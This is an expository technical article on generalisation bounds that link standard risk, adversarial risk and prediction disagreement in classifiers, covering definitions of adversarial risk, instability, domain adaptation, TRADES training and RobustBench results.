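# Disagreement-Based Generalisation Bounds Linking Adversarial and Standard Risk

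## What are standard risk, adversarial risk and disagreement?

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Learning theory studies how often such a function will err on inputs outside its training data. A disagreement-based generalisation bound is an inequality showing that one of a classifier's error rates is at most another error rate plus a term that measures how often two sets of predictions differ. This term compares only predictions, so measuring it doesn't require the correct labels. The two error rates may apply to the same data with and without deliberate tampering, as in adversarial robustness, or to two different populations of data, as in domain adaptation, which studies classifiers that must work on data unlike their training data.

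### Standard risk

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of possible inputs and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of labels. The theory assumes that examples $(x,y)$ arrive independently from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes how common each kind of example is and which the learner does not know. The 0-1 loss of a classifier $h$ on an example is $\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]$: it equals 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Standard risk is the average of this loss over the whole distribution, or equivalently the probability of a mistake on a fresh example:

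$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\big]=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq y].$$

A standard risk of 0.05 means one mistake in twenty, on average. Standard risk is also called true risk, generalisation error or error rate. The empirical risk $\hat R_S(h)$ is the fraction of a finite sample $S$ of $n$ examples that $h$ mislabels. Training algorithms usually minimise a smoother substitute for the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 loss jumps between 0 and 1 and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Researchers then use the 0-1 loss to evaluate the result.

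### Adversarial risk

Very small changes to an input can change a neural network's prediction, even changes that a person would not notice. To study this, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, describe the adversary by a perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, the set of inputs to which it may change $x$. The usual example is the $\ell_\infty$ ball,

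$$\mathcal{U}(x)=\{z\in\mathcal{X}:\|x-z\|_\infty\le\gamma\},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. For an image this means that the adversary may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\gamma$. Adversarial risk, which many papers call robust risk, is the probability that some point of the perturbation set receives a label other than the true label of $x$:

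$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathbb{1}[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

The supremum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees the test point before choosing how to change it. A single misclassified point in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ is enough to incur the full loss. Montasser and his co-authors require only that $\mathcal{U}(x)$ be non-empty, but most work lets the adversary leave the input unchanged, so that $x$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Adversarial risk is then never smaller than standard risk, and the two are equal when $\mathcal{U}(x)=\{x\}$. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the gap between them boundary risk, since it comes from inputs that $h$ labels correctly but that lie within the adversary's reach of a decision boundary.

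Small changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x+b$ and predicts a label from its sign. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows that an $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\gamma$ can shift this score by $\gamma\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. For an image of 784 pixels with every weight equal to $1$ or $-1$, a change of 0.01 per pixel can move the score by 7.84, because the adversary can choose the sign of each change so that every pixel shifts the score in the same direction.

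The definition of adversarial risk compares $h$'s label for the moved point $z$ with the true label of the original point $x$, so $h$ can have positive adversarial risk even if it labels every point correctly. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed on $[-1, 1]$, the true label is "positive" exactly when $x\ge 0$, and $h$ applies this same rule. Its standard risk is zero. With $\gamma=0.1$, the adversary can push any input within 0.1 of zero across the threshold. These inputs make up a tenth of the distribution, so the adversarial risk is 0.1.

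Some researchers regard that as a defect. Diochnos and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, argue for an error-region definition, under which the adversary succeeds only by moving the input to a point that the classifier mislabels. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it also changes the label given by a reference classifier. Under either definition, the threshold classifier above has zero adversarial risk (taking the true labels as the reference for the second). The convention of Montasser and his co-authors is harmless when perturbations are too small to change an input's true class, which is the case people usually have in mind for images, but it becomes a substantive assumption when classes touch. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) reviews other definitions that let the adversary move the data by a map or perturb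 the whole data distribution.

### Disagreement

The disagreement of two classifiers is the probability that they give different labels to the same input:

$$\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,h')=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq h'(x)].$$

This formula does not involve the label $y$, so disagreement can be estimated by running both classifiers on unlabelled inputs and counting the mismatches. For two classifiers fixed in advance, the fraction of mismatches on 10,000 inputs is within two percentage points of the true value with probability above 99.9 per cent. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded quantities strays far from its mean. *Black-box Generalization of Machine Teaching* (2022), a paper on active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, uses a version of disagreement that is built from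 losses and also needs no labels. It defines the disagreement at an input as the largest difference between the two classifiers' losses over all labels the input might have. With the 0-1 loss this reduces to counting mismatches, because wherever the predictions differ, some label makes one classifier right and the other wrong.

Risk and disagreement are close relatives. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use a single symbol for both, because the second function in the comparison may be the true labelling rule or just another classifier. They also rely on a triangle inequality. If $h$ errs on an example, then either $h'$ errs on it too or the two classifiers disagree there. Hence

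$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\le R_{\mathcal{D}}(h')+\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,h'),$$

and the same holds with $h$ and $h'$ exchanged. Suppose a bank has tested an old fraud detector thoroughly and knows that it errs on 4 per cent of transactions. A new detector that disagrees with the old one on 3 per cent of transactions must have a risk between 1 and 7 per cent on the same distribution, and the bank has not labelled a single further transaction to learn this.

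Disagreement alone cannot show that a classifier is accurate, since two copies of a useless classifier have zero disagreement. Every bound of this kind therefore needs some risk already established by labelled data or an assumption, and uses disagreement to extend that knowledge to unlabelled data.

A single classifier's predictions can also be compared with each other. Its instability is the probability that its label for $x$ differs from its label for some point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Like disagreement, instability does not depend on the true labels. If a classifier's own outputs replace the true labels, such a comparison can become an ordinary risk on the relabelled distribution.

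### What a generalisation bound promises

A learner has access only to a sample from $\mathcal{D}$. If a classifier is fixed before the sample is drawn, its empirical risk is an average of independent zeros and ones, which approaches the standard risk as the sample grows. But a learning algorithm chooses a classifier that does well on the sample, so that classifier's empirical risk may understate its standard risk. Uniform convergence addresses this problem by covering the whole hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of classifiers from which the algorithm chooses. It holds when sample averages are close to true averages for every member of $\mathcal{H}$ at once, including whichever one the algorithm selects.

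Zhao gives the simplest case, a class with finitely many members. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every $h\in\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\le\hat R_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal{H}|)+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Most generalisation bounds consist of the error on the sample plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the richness of the class. For a finite class, the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier and adds up the probabilities of failure. The size of the class enters only through a logarithm, so the second term grows slowly as the search covers more classifiers. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this term is about 0.014 for a single classifier and about 0.030 for a class of a million.

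Most useful classes are infinite, so their richness needs another measure. The VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, applies to classifiers with two labels. A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible assignment of labels to those points, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but no arrangement of four points allows all sixteen, so the VC dimension of lines is 3. The number of parameters is a poor guide in general: the rule that takes the sign of $\sin(ax)$ has one parameter, $a$, and infinite VC dimension. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state a bound in which the extra term is

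$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. For lines in the plane, with 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about 0.12. The bound must hold for every distribution, however awkward, and it pays for that generality.

Rademacher complexity takes the actual data into account. Give each of the $n$ inputs a random sign $\sigma_i$, plus or minus one with equal probability, and ask how well the best member of the class can match this noise:

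$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\mathcal{H})=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

For labels $\pm1$, a class with one member scores 0 and a class that can fit any labelling of the sample scores 1. (Constants need care across papers. Redko and his co-authors put a factor of 2 into the definition, while Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, put it into the bound.)

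Both measures can give uninformative bounds for large neural networks. The VC bounds that Zhao derives for networks become informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable to the number of parameters, and many networks in use have far more parameters than examples. Experiments have also shown that deep networks can fit random labels almost perfectly, which pushes their Rademacher complexity close to its maximum. A bound above 1 on an error rate is called vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. A theorem that bounds adversarial risk by a standard risk plus a complexity term may therefore be correct but vacuous for a particular network.

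Uniform convergence can hold for standard risk but fail for adversarial risk. Montasser and colleagues construct classes with VC dimension at most 1 whose adversarial losses have arbitrarily large VC dimension. Yin and colleagues cite a practical example from 2018, a network trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) that reached about 96 per cent adversarial accuracy on its training images but only 47 per cent on test images. The gap was much smaller without attacks. This is a good part of the appeal of approaches that use standard risk, for which generalisation is easier to guarantee.

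### Domain adaptation

Everything above assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Domain adaptation involves two distributions. The source domain $\mathcal{S}$ provides labelled training data, and the target domain $\mathcal{T}$, where the classifier will be used, provides inputs with few or no labels. The goal is a small target risk $R_{\mathcal{T}}(h)$, but the learner can only measure the source risk $R_{\mathcal{S}}(h)$ with the labels it has.

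Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user. People mostly agree on what spam is, but each receives a different mixture of email. Redko and colleagues add an example from oceanography, in which a system trained to recognise fish in video of the Mediterranean will probably fail in the Indian Ocean because species of the same families look different there.

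More labelled source data shrinks the gap between the empirical and the true source risk, but not the gap between source risk and target risk. Unlabelled target data alone can show how the inputs have changed, but may not show whether the rule that connects inputs to labels has changed as well. Some assumption therefore has to link the domains. A common one is covariate shift, under which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Ben-David and his co-authors instead assume that at least one classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and they use disagreement to measure the rest of the gap.

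### Why compare predictions?

The practical reason for using disagreement is that labels are hard to get. A new email user labels a few messages at most, and a fish expert has limited time to watch video. Labelling perturbed inputs by hand is even harder, since the $\ell_\infty$ ball around a single photograph contains more variants than anyone could inspect. The definition of adversarial risk assigns them all the label of the original, but most photographs have no label. Predictions need only one run of the classifier per input and are available for any input from any domain, before or after an attack.

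Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, apply this to deep networks. They train one classifier to disagree with another and use the result, together with unlabelled test data, to bound the error on a new distribution. They report that earlier methods gave either vacuous bounds or estimates that were accurate on average but far too optimistic for a sizeable share of the shifts. Their guarantee is only "almost" provable because it needs a condition that held in practically all of their tests but cannot be proved from the unlabelled data.

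## How does relabelling turn disagreement into standard risk?

If a second classifier supplies the labels, the standard risk of the first equals the disagreement between the two, so any theorem about standard risk also applies to disagreement. Instability and adversarial risk can be written as standard risks in the same way once an attack map has moved the inputs. The algebra is short, but choosing the label for a moved input is harder. Researchers do this in three ways, and the resulting risks can differ greatly.

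### Changing the labels

Choose a classifier $g$ as the labeller. Draw an input $x$ from $\mathcal{D}$, throw away its true label and attach $g(x)$ instead. If $\mathcal{D}_g$ denotes the distribution of the pairs $(x,g(x))$, the standard risk of $h$ on it is

$$R_{\mathcal{D}_g}(h)=\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)\neq g(x)]=\mathrm{dis}_{\mathcal{D}}(h,g).$$

The connection follows directly from the definitions of disagreement and standard risk. Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*, define a risk for any pair of models and note that it becomes the usual risk when the second model is the function that produces the true labels.

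Suppose the bank with the old fraud detector is considering a family of new ones and wants to know how often each would disagree with the old one. It runs the old detector on 10,000 fresh transactions and treats the outputs as labels. The VC bound that Redko and colleagues state then applies. Relabelling doesn't change the family's VC dimension, because shattering depends only on which labellings the family can produce. For a family with VC dimension 3, the margin of 0.12 calculated earlier for lines in the plane now limits how far any new detector's true disagreement with the old one can exceed its observed disagreement.

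The bank must choose the old detector before it collects the transactions. If both classifiers can vary, the guarantee has to cover every pair at once. For this case, Deng and colleagues study a version of Rademacher complexity that measures how closely the mismatches between the best-fitting pair of classifiers follow random signs.

### Moving the inputs

Disagreement compares two classifiers at one input, while instability compares one classifier at two inputs. The construction therefore needs an attack map. Let $a_h$ send $x$ to some point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$ where $h$ gives a different label from $h(x)$, if there is such a point, and leave $x$ alone otherwise. Then attach to the moved point the label $h(x)$, which $h$ gave before the move. On the distribution of the pairs $(a_h(x),h(x))$, the standard risk of $h$ is

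$$\Pr[h(a_h(x))\neq h(x)]=\Pr[\exists z\in\mathcal{U}(x): h(z)\neq h(x)]=I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}),$$

where $I_{\mathcal{U}}$ stands for instability. If $h$ changes its label somewhere in $\mathcal{U}(x)$, the map finds such a point and $h$ errs there. If it doesn't, the input stays where it was and $h$ agrees with its own label. (For continuous inputs, the map must also be regular enough for these probabilities to exist. Digital images of a given size avoid the problem, because there are only finitely many of them.)

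In the earlier threshold example, $h$ outputs "positive" when $x\ge0$, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.1. An input at 0.04 might move to $-0.05$ and keep its label "positive". The classifier outputs "negative" there, so this is an error on the new data. An input at 0.5 does not move and causes no error. As before, a tenth of all inputs can cross the threshold, so the instability and the risk on the new data are both 0.1. If $h$ labelled the inputs after the move instead of before it, every classifier would have zero risk on the new data.

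To obtain adversarial risk, keep the true label $y$ and change what the map looks for. Let $b_h$ send $(x,y)$ to some point of $\mathcal{U}(x)$ that $h$ does not label $y$, if there is one, and leave $x$ alone otherwise. Then

$$\Pr[h(b_h(x,y))\neq y]=\Pr[\exists z\in\mathcal{U}(x): h(z)\neq y]=R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}).$$

The map $a_h$ does not work for this purpose because it can correct errors. Suppose there are two labels and $h$ already misclassifies $x$. If $a_h$ moves $x$ to a point where $h$ predicts the other label, that prediction is correct, whereas an adversary trying to cause errors would leave $x$ unchanged.

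Both identities describe one classifier at a time. Changing $h$ changes the map and therefore the distribution, so a guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution does not automatically apply. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, avoid this problem by transforming the classifiers instead of the data. They replace each classifier with a function whose risk on the original data is at least the classifier's adversarial risk, then apply standard learning theory to these functions. For linear classifiers and neural networks, they obtain error rates of the same order as for the original functions.

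### Which label should a moved point carry?

The function $c$ gives the true label of every input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos and colleagues sort existing definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare with $h(z)$, the prediction at the moved point. In relabelling terms, choosing what to compare with $h(z)$ means choosing the label.

| Definition | Label on the moved point $z$ | The adversary succeeds if some $z\in\mathcal{U}(x)$ has |
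|---|---|---|
| Constant-in-the-ball, or corrupted instance | $c(x)$, the true label of the original point | $h(z)\neq c(x)$ |
| Exact-in-the-ball, or error region | $c(z)$, the true label of the moved point | $h(z)\neq c(z)$ |
| Prediction change, or instability | $h(x)$, the classifier's own label | $h(z)\neq h(x)$ |

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use the "in-the-ball" names in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, and *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) matches them with the older names. Deng and his co-authors call the constant-in-the-ball risk "model-label" robust risk. Unqualified, "adversarial risk" means the constant-in-the-ball risk.

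The definitions can give very different numbers for the same classifier. Suppose inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the adversary may flip up to three of them. The true label is "positive" when bits 1 and 2 are both 1, but the classifier answers "positive" only when bits 1 to 20 are all 1. It misses almost every positive input, so its standard risk is about 25 per cent. The formulas of Diochnos and his co-authors give an instability of only 0.13 per cent, because the classifier answers "negative" nearly everywhere and three flips rarely change that. The constant-in-the-ball risk is 25.03 per cent, barely above the standard risk. The exact-in-the-ball risk is 100 per cent, because the adversary can turn any input into one the classifier gets wrong. At most two flips set bits 1 and 2 to 1, which makes the true label "positive", and a third, if needed, puts a 0 among bits 3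 to 20, so the classifier still answers "negative". Diochnos and his co-authors show that FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm, produces overly strict classifiers of this sort for a large set of target functions.

If no permitted perturbation changes the true label, then $c(z)=c(x)$, so the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risks are equal. If the classifier is also right on every unperturbed input, instability equals both. Even photographs do not always meet the first condition. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes scaling studies on CIFAR-10 in which adversarial accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

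Evaluating the constant-in-the-ball risk at $x$ requires only the label of $x$ and access to $h$, and the definition still makes sense when labels are noisy and no true function $c$ exists. But as the threshold example showed, a perfect classifier can have positive risk under this definition. Gourdeau and her co-authors give a more extreme case, parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits reverses the true label, so the perfect classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that if the adversary can reach every input, a constant function minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk, whereas the true function minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk.

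The exact-in-the-ball definition requires true labels at perturbed points, which a training sample may not determine. Gourdeau and colleagues illustrate this with data in which bits 1 and 2 are always equal. The true label is either bit 1 or bit 2. Because the bits always match, no sample can show which, and a learner that picks either one has zero standard risk. An adversary who flips one of these bits makes the two candidate labels differ. Any learner has an expected exact-in-the-ball risk of 1/2 or more for at least one of the two possible labelling rules, however many examples it receives.

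Some authors define robustness by whether a prediction changes, without using true labels. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition and connects it with differential privacy, a standard of data protection that also doesn't depend on correct answers. It requires that altering one record in a database barely alter an algorithm's output. Under the prediction-change definition, a classifier that labels everything "cat" is perfectly robust, and its adversarial risk equals its standard risk, which may be very high.

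The choice of label also determines the kind of distribution shift the attack produces. With exact-in-the-ball labels, the moved data follow the same labelling rule as the original data, so the attack is a form of covariate shift. With constant-in-the-ball labels, the moved data may not follow that rule. In the threshold example, the attacked data contain inputs just below zero labelled "positive", all of which the true rule misclassifies.

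### Being wrong and being unstable

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, an adversarial error occurs at $x$ exactly when $h$ is wrong at $x$, meaning $h(x)\neq y$, or unstable at $x$, meaning its prediction changes somewhere in $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Adversarial risk therefore equals standard risk plus the probability that $h$ is unstable, minus the probability that it is both wrong and unstable.

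To prove this, suppose first that $h$ is wrong at $x$. The adversary can leave the input unchanged, because $x$ belongs to $\mathcal{U}(x)$. Now suppose that $h$ is right at $x$ but unstable. Then some $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ has $h(z)\neq h(x)=y$, and the adversary can cause an error by moving the input to $z$. If $h$ is both right and stable at $x$, every $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ has $h(z)=h(x)=y$, so the adversary cannot cause an error. The argument works for any number of labels and does not require $y$ to be a function of $x$.

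The probability that at least one of two events occurs is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur, so

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})=R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})-\Pr[h\text{ is wrong and unstable at }x].$$

The subtracted term is at least zero and at most the smaller of the other two. Hence

$$\max\{R_{\mathcal{D}}(h),\,I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})\}\;\le\; R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})\;\le\; R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}).$$

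Suppose a classifier mislabels 80 of 1,000 test points and is unstable at 300, and that 50 points belong to both groups.

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 670 | 250 | 920 |
| Wrong | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The standard risk is 8 per cent and the instability is 30 per cent. The adversary succeeds at every point outside the "right and stable" cell, which gives an adversarial risk of 33 per cent. The upper bound is 38 per cent, because the sum counts 50 points twice. (The map $a_h$ with true labels attached would have produced only 280 errors if there are two classes, since it repairs the 50 mistakes that are also unstable.)

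The upper bound is useful because its two parts can be estimated from different data. One can estimate the 8 per cent from a modest labelled sample and the 30 per cent from a much larger unlabelled one, and conclude that the adversarial risk is between 30 and 38 per cent. Finding the overlap of 50 requires attacking labelled points, and anyone who can do that can measure adversarial risk directly. The bound overstates adversarial risk by at most the standard risk, so for a classifier that errs on 1 per cent of inputs it is at most one percentage point too high.

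Neither bound holds under the exact-in-the-ball definition. The strict classifier of bit strings has a standard risk of about 25 per cent and an instability of 0.13 per cent, but its exact-in-the-ball risk is 100 per cent, far above their sum. The perfect threshold classifier violates the lower bound, because its instability is 0.1 and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero.

For large networks, nobody can compute $a_h$ exactly, so researchers search $\mathcal{U}(x)$ with an attack algorithm that may miss points. If an attack finds only 240 of the 300 unstable points in the example, the measured instability is 24 per cent and the supposed upper bound is 32 per cent, which is below the true adversarial risk of 33 per cent. A valid upper bound needs a method that can prove stability, and such methods exist for some networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attacks,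 lists a small verifiable network with a proven adversarial accuracy of at least 32.24 per cent on CIFAR-10. The leaderboard's attacks leave 32.64 per cent of test images correctly classified, so the true adversarial accuracy is known to within 0.4 points.

### When standard risk is zero and adversarial risk is one

Without the instability term, standard risk would give no upper bound on adversarial risk. Take inputs uniformly distributed on $[0,1]$, let every true label be "positive", and let the adversary move an input by up to 0.1. The classifier $h$ answers "negative" at the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and "positive" everywhere else. A random input hits one of these points with probability zero, so the standard risk is zero. But every input is within 0.1 of one of them, so the adversarial risk is 1. The instability is also 1, as the identity requires. For a weaker adversary,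 the same construction works with more points, as long as neighbouring points are at most twice the maximum perturbation apart and the outermost points are no further than the maximum perturbation from the ends of the interval.

An ordinary test set of any size would almost surely miss the five points, so it would not reveal the flaw. The flaw also does not come from the definition of adversarial risk, because every true label is "positive" and the exact-in-the-ball risk is also 1.

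Mislabelled training data can produce a more realistic version of this example. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) considers classifiers that fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and so give the wrong answer at each mislabelled point. If the classes are well separated, the adversarial risk is at least the probability that a fresh input lies close enough for an adversary to move it to one of these points. With enough wrong labels scattered through the data, that probability can be large even if the errors at these points hardly affect standard risk.

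### Using another classifier's labels

In the upper bound $R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+I_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})$, the classifier $h$ acts as its own labeller. Any classifier $g$ can take over this job:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})\le R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}_g)+R_{\mathcal{D}}(g).$$

The first term on the right is the adversarial risk of $h$ when $g(x)$ replaces the true label of $x$. To prove the inequality, suppose the adversary succeeds at $(x,y)$, so that some $z\in\mathcal{U}(x)$ has $h(z)\neq y$. If $g(x)=y$, then $h(z)\neq g(x)$, so the adversary also succeeds on the relabelled data. If $g(x)\neq y$, then $g$ misclassifies $x$. Every adversarial error therefore falls under at least one of the two events on the right, and adding their probabilities gives the inequality.

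With $g=h$, the first term is the instability of $h$ and the inequality reduces to the earlier upper bound. If the adversary can't move anything, it becomes the triangle inequality for risk and disagreement. The argument also works with $y$ and $g(x)$ exchanged, so

$$\big|R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})-R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D}_g)\big|\le R_{\mathcal{D}}(g).$$

An adversarial risk measured against pseudo-labels therefore differs from the true adversarial risk by at most the labeller's standard risk. In the example with 1,000 points, using a separate labeller with a risk of 2 per cent would give a measured adversarial risk between 31 and 35 per cent for $h$. The resulting upper bound would be at most 37 per cent, slightly tighter than the 38 per cent obtained when $h$ is its own labeller.

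The labeller $g$ need not be robust, because the inequality involves it only at unperturbed inputs. For example, RobustBench includes an ordinarily trained network that classifies 94.78 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but none under attack. Using its labels to estimate another network's adversarial risk would still give a figure within 5.22 points of the true value, apart from sampling error and the limits of the attack. This is one reason to expect unlabelled data to help with robust training, a question that *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) studies theoretically.

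Gourdeau and colleagues prove a similar inequality for exact-in-the-ball risk. If two functions differ at some point $z$ within the adversary's reach, any third function must differ from at least one of them at $z$. In their version, all three terms are adversarial risks because the labels must be correct at the perturbed points, so a fragile labeller does not help. They use the inequality in an impossibility result, which shows that if the sample does not distinguish two candidate ground truths, the learner's output cannot be robustly close to both.

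### TRADES

The best-known use of this split is a training method called TRADES (for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization"), which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive from an exact equation:

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h;\mathcal{D})=R_{\mathcal{D}}(h)+R_{\mathrm{bdy}}(h;\mathcal{D}).$$

They call standard risk "natural error" and $R_{\mathrm{bdy}}$, the boundary risk introduced earlier, "boundary error". Boundary error counts only correctly classified points, so no point counts towards both errors. In the table of 1,000 points, natural error is 8 per cent and boundary error is 25 per cent, which gives an adversarial risk of $8+25=33$ per cent.

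Later descriptions sometimes omit the condition that $h$ is right at $x$. *THAT* (2021), which proposes another training method, still states an equality but describes boundary risk as the probability that some nearby point receives a different label from $x$. This probability is the instability, and using it brings the right-hand side to 38 per cent. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* treats a mistake as a standard error, not an adversarial one, if the classifier already disagrees with the reference classifier at the original point.

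To turn the equation into a training method, Zhang and his co-authors work with two labels, $\pm1$, and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, and they replace the 0-1 loss with a surrogate loss $\phi$ such as the hinge loss $\phi(\alpha)=\max\{1-\alpha,0\}$. This loss is small when the score has the correct sign by a comfortable margin. Their main theorem states that

$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(f)-R^*\le\psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\phi\big(f(x)f(z)/\lambda\big).$$

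Here $R^*$ is the lowest standard risk of any classifier, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on clean data, $R_\phi^*$ is its lowest possible value, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess standard risk, and is the identity for the hinge loss. The theorem requires $\phi(0)\ge1$. If the adversary can change the sign of the score, $f(x)f(z)$ is zero or negative for some $z$, so a decreasing loss such as the hinge is at least 1 there. The last term is therefore at least as large as the instability.

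That last term does not contain $y$, so it can be estimated from unlabelled data. To reach it, the proof drops the condition that $h$ is right at $x$, which turns the exact split into an upper bound based on instability. The bound therefore counts twice any point where the classifier is both wrong and unstable. Suppose training makes the classifier stable at the 50 such points in the example without correcting its answers. Instability falls from 30 to 25 per cent and the bound falls from 38 to 33, but the adversarial risk stays at 33. MART, a 2020 method, responds to this weakness. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), MART was motivated by the fact that TRADES pulls the outputs for clean and attacked inputs together whether or not the clean input is correctly classified, and MART treats misclassified inputs separately.

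The bound is provably tight in the worst case, meaning that for some distributions and classifiers the two sides nearly coincide. In a test on handwritten digits, with ones and threes as the two classes, the gap was less than 0.007. This is weak evidence about harder tasks, because telling ones from threes is very easy and the networks kept more than 99.3 per cent adversarial accuracy.

The left-hand side of the theorem compares adversarial risk with the best possible standard risk, which may be impossible for any robust classifier to achieve. In the paper's example, inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and labels alternate between short intervals, each as long as the adversary's reach. The perfect classifier has a standard risk of 0 and an adversarial risk of 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has 1/2 for both, and no classifier has a lower adversarial risk. Unlike the example with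 five bad points, this one depends on the constant-in-the-ball definition, since the exact-in-the-ball risk of the perfect classifier is zero.

Whether minimising a surrogate loss on attacked data also minimises adversarial risk is a separate question. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes when it does for a family of losses that includes the hinge loss. For a given data distribution, minimising the surrogate minimises adversarial risk if and only if the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk is unique, apart from differences that do not affect that risk.

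#### Training and results

With more than two classes, TRADES minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{z\in\mathcal{U}(x)}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(z)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a multi-class loss such as cross-entropy. For each training image, the algorithm searches for a point $z$ at which the network's output differs as much as possible from its output at $x$. The search starts from $x$ plus a little random noise, because the difference has zero gradient at $x$ itself. It then takes small steps that increase the difference and returns to the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. This is an approximate version of the map $a_h$, with the network's own output as the label. The adversarial training that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 corresponds to $b_h$, because it searches for a point with a high loss against the true label.

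A larger $1/\lambda$ gives stability more weight. When Zhang and his co-authors raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.31 to 81.72 per cent, while accuracy under attack rose from 26.53 to 50.64 per cent. With $1/\lambda=6$ and a larger network, they reported 84.92 per cent clean accuracy and 56.61 per cent under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 87.30 per cent clean accuracy and 47.04 per cent under attack for the method of Madry and colleagues. The winning entry in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions, was based on TRADES.

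These figures are now history. RobustBench evaluates networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and under it the adversarial accuracy of the same TRADES network is 53.08 per cent. As of April 2026 this put it 67th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10. Subtracting standard risk from adversarial risk gives the boundary error of each network, in per cent:

| Network | Standard risk | Boundary error | Adversarial risk |
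|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.22 | 94.78 | 100.00 |
| Madry and colleagues (2018) | 12.86 | 43.10 | 55.96 |
| TRADES (2019) | 15.08 | 31.84 | 46.92 |
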